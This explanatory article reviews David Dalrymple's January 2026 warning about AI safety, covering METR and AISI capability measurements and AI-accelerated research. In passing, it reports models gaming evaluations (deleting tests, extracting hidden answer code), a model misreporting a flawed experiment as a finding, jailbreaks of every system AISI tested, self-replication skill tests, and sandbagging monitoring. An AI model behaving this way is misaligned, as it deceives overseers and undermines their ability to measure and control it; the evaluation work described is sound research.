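# David Dalrymple's January 2026 warning that the world may not have time to prepare for AI safety risks

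## What did Dalrymple tell the Guardian?

David Dalrymple told the Guardian's Dan Milmo, in an interview published on 4 January 2026, that AI was moving so fast there might not be time to get ahead of it on safety. Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, is a software engineer and AI safety researcher. He was then a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, and ran its £59 million programme on safe AI. He expected AI systems to manage a full day of research and development work by late 2026. He also thought it reasonable to project that within five years machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people.

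Dalrymple was referring to the successors of today's frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these models, and the article included some of its figures alongside Dalrymple's comments.

### His words and the reporter's

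Dalrymple told the Guardian he was concerned about systems that can do everything humans do "to get things done in the world, but better". He said humans would then be "outcompeted in all of the domains that we need to be dominant in" if they are to keep control of their civilisation and planet. The web portal GMX quotes both remarks in *Tech expert fears the world won't 'have time' to prepare*, its version of the interview, which keeps much of what he said word for word.

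In Dalrymple's argument, machines first overtake people at everything that matters for running a society, and people then lose control of it. He put no date on either step. The argument does not depend on machines malfunctioning or rebelling. A company whose obedient AI managers outperform its human ones has a reason to let them make more decisions, and its rivals have the same reason.

In the longer of his two forecasts, Dalrymple said it is "not science fiction" to expect that "within five years most economically valuable tasks will be performed by machines", and that they will do them better and more cheaply than humans. He was defending the projection as reasonable, which is weaker than saying it will happen, and he gave no probability. He also spoke of tasks, and a job usually includes many tasks, so his forecast could come true while many people kept their jobs.

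In his nearer forecast, Dalrymple expected AI systems to be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), an Indian trade site's rewrite of the Guardian story. Milmo paraphrased the date and the measure, and quoted Dalrymple directly only on the consequence, a "further acceleration of capabilities", because AI could then improve itself in the mathematics and computer science that go into building AI. The paraphrase leaves unclear whether "a day" means a single task that takes a skilled person a day or everything a researcher does in a day, including deciding what to work on. A model that finishes day-long coding tasks half the time might satisfy the first, easier reading but fall well short of the second.

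Milmo also paraphrased Dalrymple as saying that the public sector and AI companies differed in how well they understood the coming breakthroughs. In the accompanying quotation, Dalrymple said that "things are moving really fast" but gave no example of something the companies knew and officials did not.

Dalrymple said governments should not assume that advanced AI systems are reliable. He said the science needed to justify that trust is "just not likely to materialise in time", which he blamed on economic pressure. The "next best thing", which he said people "may be able to" do in time, was to "control and mitigate the downsides". *AI Advancing Too Fast?*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, adds that he called for more technical research on understanding and managing how advanced systems behave.

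Dalrymple said that if progress outruns safety, the result would be a "destabilisation of security and economy". He also said the same progress "could actually be good" and that many people at the frontier hope it will be. Elsewhere that month, he wrote that AI would probably turn out well. But he told the Guardian that the situation was "very high risk" and that human civilisation was "on the whole sleepwalking into this transition". The sleepwalking remark criticises governments and companies for not preparing seriously, more than it describes how fast AI is improving.

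### How the message changed in republication

Other outlets rewrote the interview within days. GMX used the same agency text as Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026), which ran on 8 January under the heading "Stranger than Fiction". The agency's writer reported that Dalrymple wanted people to be "alarmed", though his own word in the next paragraph was "concerned".

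Five outlets altered the story more by leaving out either Dalrymple's forecast for late 2026, which could fail within the year, or his remark that the change "could actually be good". GMX and NDTV kept the remark but not the forecast. Storyboard18 kept the forecast but not the remark, as did *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*, in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, and *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026), on the technology news site DigiconAsia.

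Storyboard18 and NDTV also changed the strength of the claims Milmo had quoted. Storyboard18 reported that machines "will likely" do most valuable tasks, but Dalrymple had said only that this was "not science fiction to project" and had not given a probability. Both outlets weakened his claim that the science of reliability was "not likely" to arrive in time, writing that it "may not".

Some rewrites changed or added to his claims. Storyboard18 expanded the "further acceleration" into a "recursive feedback loop of intelligence growth". This is a much stronger claim, because an acceleration may be a single boost, while each improvement in a feedback loop helps to produce the next. The Tribune changed the forecast from late 2026 to "by 2026". It also attributed to Dalrymple the figure that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, which NDTV correctly credited to AISI.

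DigiconAsia's editors departed furthest from what Dalrymple said. They wrote in their summary line of "risking civilization's control by late 2026, according to ARIA". Dalrymple had given that date only for his prediction about a day of research work. The site also attributed his warning to ARIA, the agency that employed him.

### ARIA and its programme directors

Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, was giving a personal forecast, not stating government policy or the agency's view. Readers may take him for a government spokesman because ARIA is publicly funded, and GMX called it "the UK Government's Aria agency". But ministers do not run it. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ARIA's sponsor at the time, lets the agency decide which programmes to run and control the timing and content of its announcements.

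ARIA's independence from ministers has limits. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, a minister funds ARIA through grants, may attach conditions to them, and may give ARIA directions in the interests of national security, which it must obey. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that the government has since abolished DSIT and moved its responsibilities to other departments. Independence from ministers is also little evidence of distance from the AI industry. Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new role at the AI company Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

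ARIA is small for a public research funder. At the end of March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, and it had spent £152.3 million over the previous year, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). Parliament wanted it to take risks. Under the heading *The Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, the Act lets it favour research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure".

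Each programme depends heavily on its programme director, who chooses the goal, funds the researchers, and redirects or stops work that is not going well. The post usually lasts three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) traces this arrangement to the American defence research agency DARPA and its predecessor. The time limit is meant to make directors decide quickly. Dalrymple handed over to his colleague Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became a technical advisor.

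According to his CV, Dalrymple earned a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at 16, which he says makes him the youngest person to receive a graduate degree there. He began doctorates at MIT, where he studied AI under the pioneer Marvin Minsky, and then in biophysics at Harvard, but finished neither. He spent about a year coordinating laboratories that hoped to simulate a tiny worm's whole nervous system, worked as an engineer at Twitter, and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. From 2021 he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he first worked on the philosophy of ethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth "in case that exists". He then turned to an engineering approach that grew into Safeguarded AI, his programme at ARIA.

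### Alignment and proof

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, or what is good. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to fix code that fails a test, and the AI deletes the test. It had the skill to edit the code, but it pursued a passing result instead of working software. Reliability requires more than alignment, since a system with the right aim can still make mistakes.

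For many uses, engineers just test a system on many cases and count the failures. Dalrymple thought this inadequate where failures are very harmful. AI Frontiers' *David 'davidad' Dalrymple* summarizes one of his articles as arguing that "probably safe" is not good enough for energy grids. His programme instead pursued formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case that a model of the system covers. The specification is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do.

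Testing can miss a failure that formal verification would find. For example, a program might square a whole number, with the specification that the answer must never be negative. If it runs on a computer that stores positive and negative whole numbers in 32 bits, results that are too large can wrap round to negative values. A tester who tries every input from 0 to 46,340 sees no failure, but 46,341 gives a negative answer. Someone who verifies the program formally reasons about all the inputs at once, as in a school algebra proof, and will find the failure without having to try 46,341.

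This works only if the mathematical description of the computer includes the 32-bit limit. If the description uses ordinary arithmetic, in which no square is negative, the verifier will accept the proof and the program will still fail. A proof therefore applies to the real world only as far as the description is accurate. A squaring program is easy to describe, but describing a national power grid, and everything an AI controller must never do to it, is a research problem.

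According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aims to give AI-generated code and control systems numerical guarantees of correctness and safe failure. Intended uses include grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. AI would help write the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them. Dalrymple described a further advantage in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An AI system that learns by passing tests can find ways to pass without doing the work, but it has a much harder time fooling a proof checker, because it must show that its code is correct "for all cases – not just test cases".

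Dalrymple was talking about his own field when he told the Guardian that the science of reliability would probably come too late. In an ARIA interview on 28 November 2025, five weeks before the Guardian's article, he explained why he had just cancelled part of his programme. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He added that the last four or five models had also exceeded expectations in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

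## What did the tests of AI models show when he spoke?

The METR measurements that kept surprising Dalrymple track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a job that takes an expert two hours counts as a two-hour task even if the model finishes it in ten minutes. When the Guardian published its interview, the longest 50% horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025.

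AISI uses the same method in some of its tests of hacking ability. Both organisations' results supported Dalrymple on the speed of progress, but they were much weaker evidence about how well AI would do in ordinary work. The Guardian also left out two important details when it reported one of AISI's figures.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks it uses to test AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals it hires have about five years' relevant experience on average and work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. METR then averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

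When METR has no reliable measurement of how long a task takes humans, it usually relies on an estimate. This matters most for the longest tasks. At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The model then attempts each task several times. It will usually pass very short tasks and fail very long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rate. Two numbers fix the shape of this curve: h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calculates the horizon at any success rate p with this formula:

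horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, the part in the first brackets equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8, it equals 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than h, and much shorter if β is small.

For Opus 4.5, METR published a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to recover β:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

Dividing by 289 and taking logarithms gives 1/β ≈ 1.71, so β ≈ 0.585. Rearranging METR's formula then gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

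p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so t/h is 1.66. Raising that to the power 0.585 gives 1.35, so p is 1/2.35, or about 43%.

METR estimated that Opus 4.5 already had a more than 40% chance of finishing a task that takes an expert a working day. Its chance of success fell slowly as tasks got longer, but it was also unreliable on short tasks. By the same estimate, it had only a 71% chance of finishing a task that takes an expert an hour.

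### How far to trust the number

The 43% estimate is imprecise because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 minutes to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). With β held at 0.585, the low end would give Opus 4.5 a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and the high end would give it a 64% chance. METR doubted the high end because it had too few long tasks to rule out a very long horizon.

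The 43% chance is an average across eight-hour tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that an earlier model, GPT-5, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its own 50% horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks fell into which group could get far more use out of such a model than the average suggests.

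The curve is least reliable at very high success rates. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve should not be extended that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks. Yet even a 99% success rate would be far too low for the energy grids that Dalrymple has written about. The time horizon measures how capable models are, and it is of very little use in judging whether one is safe to put in charge of something dangerous.

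The estimates are also sensitive to models' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial, because these failures flatten the whole curve. METR tried changing the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, it cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

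A larger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and a good result is often hard to define. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. METR also compares its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents noticeably less than eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

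The trend is more reliable than the horizon estimate for any single model, because a bias that affects every model equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 29 January 2026, less than four weeks after Dalrymple's interview, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 and the one for GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

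Some of that apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March it also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The basic finding of rapid exponential growth still holds, but extending the trend by a year or two gives noticeably different forecasts with different versions of the data.

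### What AISI reported in December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025, a little over two weeks before the interview. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are changing. AISI drew on two years of tests on more than 30 systems and focused on models released up to October 2025, so the report's figures were already slightly out of date when Dalrymple spoke.

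AISI sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. On apprentice-level tasks, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In its glossary, AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of cybersecurity experience, but in its summary it gives less than one year. During 2025, it also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

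In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. On open-ended biology questions, experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, while the best model scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%.

The Guardian's article did not say that the apprentice-level tasks were all cyber tasks, so readers could easily think the result applied to apprentices in general. It also gave the 10% figure as the level "last year", which in a January 2026 article means 2025, but AISI's baseline was from early 2024. The improvement was still fast, but it took nearly two years.

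AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time was doubling every eight months. It rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the real doubling time could be shorter. Its summary is unclear about what was measured, stating that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", which sounds like a claim about test scores.

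AISI also found some progress on safety. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of requests its developer trained it to refuse. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert found a jailbreak in ten minutes. Six months later, finding one for a different model took more than seven hours. But AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to break. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much work its developer had put into them. This fits Dalrymple's view that models will not automatically become safer as they become more capable.

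### Could the models copy themselves?

AISI's most alarming figure was for self-replication, in which an AI system makes new copies of itself without anyone explicitly asking it to. A system that could do this across the internet would be very hard to shut down. RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 tests, measures the skills this would require, and AISI reported results on 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

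In each test, the model attempts a simplified version of one step in the process in a controlled environment. The steps include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI cautioned that a model that passes the simplified version of a step might still fail at the real one.

AISI thought current models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in the real world, mainly because they would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four separate steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time, even if nobody was trying to stop it. The real odds were probably worse, because the models did best on the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

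AISI was also measuring whether models could replicate themselves, but it had no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously. It also did not find models deliberately underperforming to hide their abilities, which is known as sandbagging. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though AISI acknowledged that the monitor might miss some kinds of sandbagging. A few models detected that they were in a test and acted differently.

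The self-replication results add little to Dalrymple's argument, which does not depend on an AI secretly copying itself. The growth in task length is more relevant, and AISI soon had to revise its figure for that growth.

### How AISI's figures moved in 2026

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold if it doubles every eight months. AISI published the new estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already well exceeded it.

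The two doubling times are not perfectly comparable because they cover different periods. The trend in the December report went back to early 2023, while the February estimate started in late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. Some of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may therefore come from leaving out the earlier years, when progress was slower. Even so, by the time Dalrymple spoke, models were improving faster than a doubling every eight months, the rate given beside his comments.

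The February estimate was fairly robust. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time for the same period from METR's data on software tasks, and got 4.2 months. The two organisations share a method, so their results may share some of its flaws, but they used different tasks.

AISI measured the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard here than METR's usual one. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Under those conditions, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025. AISI set the token limit low so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do.

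By May the tests were too easy. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Because the models could solve every task, the tests could show only that their time horizons were long, not how long. AISI could not tell whether these two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

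For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In the December 2025 report, models were increasingly completing the first stage of one such range but rarely the second or third. By May, Mythos Preview had completed one range, a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and had no defences, and the model started with access to them.

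AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never broke in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models beat it the first time they tried. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range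 to hold for a lot longer."

This is strong evidence that AI hacking ability grew very quickly in the eleven months after Dalrymple's warning. It does not give a new doubling time, because AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. It also does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.

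A mistake in the setup also helped the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside, though they still had no login details. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. In the next version of the range, it plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much the extra access mattered.

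## Could AI do a full day of research and development work by late 2026?

By spring 2026, AI models could finish about half of well-defined research tasks that take an expert eight hours. By that measure, Dalrymple's forecast came true months early. Nobody has clearly shown that models can finish such tasks at least 80% of the time. In December 2026, AI still could not do everything a researcher does on an ordinary working day, including choosing what to try and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

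The Guardian's paraphrase fits any of these readings. The difference matters because Dalrymple expected the milestone to speed up AI development. A model that finishes half its day-long tasks still needs someone to check which ones it finished, unlike a model that could do a researcher's whole day of work.

### Half of all day-long tasks

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to its chart. In March, METR corrected the model's 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon to just over an hour. Those figures imply about a 56% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, compared with 43% for Opus 4.5.

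The result was too close to call. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by almost five hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, just short of a working day. Almost all of the difference comes from five tasks taken from RE-Bench, a benchmark in which models try to optimise AI research code. On four of them, the success rate rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to at least 86% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The improvement therefore looks real, and it came in the kind of work Dalrymple was talking about, but the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks.

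METR is also unsure how long its tasks take people. When its researchers estimated a task's length instead of timing someone, about 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, and METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes.

An error in the other direction may cancel this out. METR's averages leave out people who failed a task, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

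METR's next major result, published on 8 May, made the answer much clearer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide interval around it, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Like AISI, METR lacked tasks long enough to measure the horizon precisely. None of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so a model that passes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. Judging Dalrymple's forecast only requires knowing that the horizon is above eight hours.

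Cheating makes the numbers even harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR (2026) does not consider any of these three estimates robust, though all of them exceed eight hours.

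In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's estimates using longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Those figures come from the news site The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If a working week is 40 hours and the estimate is three times too high, the true figure would be about 13 hours, still well over a working day.

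OpenAI announced something similar in September, reporting in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is weaker evidence than METR's because OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met a goal it set itself a year earlier.

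Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on much longer work. Its MirrorCode test requires a model to rebuild an existing program, and one model rebuilt a program of 16,000 lines. Epoch estimated that this would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks, so even the low estimate is ten working days. The range is wide because it is hard to know how long such a job would take without paying someone to do it. Rebuilding a program is also easier than designing one, since somebody has already decided what it should do.

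### Success at least 80% of the time

A company that wants to hand over a day's work without checking all of it needs a model that rarely fails. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times as long as the 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for later models, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about four hours. To succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 80 hours, or two working weeks.

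That calculation may be too pessimistic. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon, which would bring four hours up to eight. Naam (2026) got a much higher estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, despite thinking that such charts exaggerate what AI can do. Naam used Epoch's index of general AI capability to reconstruct where METR's trend would stand on 1 September and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Estimates for clean software tasks range from half a working day to more than three, and none is a direct measurement.

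### A researcher's ordinary day

Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to score and to train on. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to show. Models are therefore likely to be better at benchmark tasks than at the rest of a researcher's job.

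METR's November update, which credited models with the ability to do a week of well-defined work, supports this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a basic part of its own research, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

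Epoch came closest to testing an ordinary working day. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

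In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher would have suspected the setup, and an employer who trusted the report would have been misled about the models' abilities.

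The models are slightly better than this result suggests. They would not have failed everything if the researchers had kept a basic chart-making task, which they removed after finding that Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In a later test that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) still found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

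On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), with data on AI agents doing real research tasks inside the company. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a model after training.

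These figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, less than a tenth of the working week reported from METR's tests. The gap is even wider at 80% reliability, where Naam's comparisons imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. METR screens its tasks for errors, but a researcher can easily give an agent a task that is badly explained or turns out to be impossible, and an experienced colleague would fail at some of those too. I expect most of the gap would remain even without such tasks, because the models Epoch tested also failed on tasks that its own employees do regularly.

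A working day is also rarely a single task. METR would count eight unrelated one-hour jobs as a one-hour task done eight times, not as an eight-hour task. By its curve, Opus 4.6 had an 81% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 56% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. If success on one job did not affect the next, the model would finish all eight one-hour jobs only about 19% of the time. Somebody has to find and fix the failures, and at OpenAI people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

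AI can speed up a researcher's work without being able to do a full day of it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

### How bold was the forecast?

Anyone could have checked Dalrymple's forecast against METR's trend in January 2026. The starting point was Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so the 50% horizon had to double 0.73 times to reach it:

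log₂(480/289) ≈ 0.73

The 80% horizon had to double 4.15 times:

log₂(480/27) ≈ 4.15

The dates depend on how fast horizons double, and they doubled faster in more recent years on METR's original set of tasks. The table assumes both horizons grow at the same rate, which METR considers roughly right.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Eight hours at 50% | Eight hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
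| Since 2019 | 196 days | April 2026 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | March 2026 | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | February 2026 | February 2027 |

Late 2026 was a cautious forecast if the model only has to succeed half the time. Even the slowest trend reached eight hours in April, and Mythos Preview passed eight hours by early May. The forecast was bold for a success rate of 80%, since even the fastest trend at that rate reached eight hours only in early 2027. Dalrymple followed METR's measurements closely, so he may well have had a harder standard in mind than 50% success on a day-long coding task.

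The forecast also depended on the trend continuing, which was not certain. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. Its best guess was that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. By November the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months.

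A later analysis makes this more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a slight improvement can move a model through that whole range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes before Dalrymple spoke, and their horizons kept doubling at about the same pace.

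## Does automating AI research make AI improve faster?

AI is already making AI improve faster at one leading company, Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. This supports Dalrymple's forecast of a "further acceleration of capabilities". It is less clear whether the acceleration will become self-sustaining. A September calculation estimated that the feedback was too weak for that but getting stronger.

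### How the loop works

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better software, such as more efficient training methods. To find better software, a researcher thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on AI chips and interprets the result. An AI model can help with each step. If it helps the company find a better training method, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, which then helps more in the next round.

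The steps that AI cannot speed up limit the gain. If a share s of the research cycle runs k times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI does 60% of the work in a research cycle ten times as fast. The whole cycle then runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the cycle would run only 2.5 times as fast. But if AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the cycle would run about 5.3 times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over the remaining tasks, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

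The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and they probably don't. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, looked at Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half their time, and the other half were a strict bottleneck, the staff would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Assuming the new code was as good as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

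AI's help with research is also growing quickly. In METR's pilot experiment, replacing Opus 4.6 with a model only about four months newer produced a gain of about 1.8-fold. But the experiment tested only one task, making a training script run faster.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The team used an internal version of Epoch's index of general AI capability to compare the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

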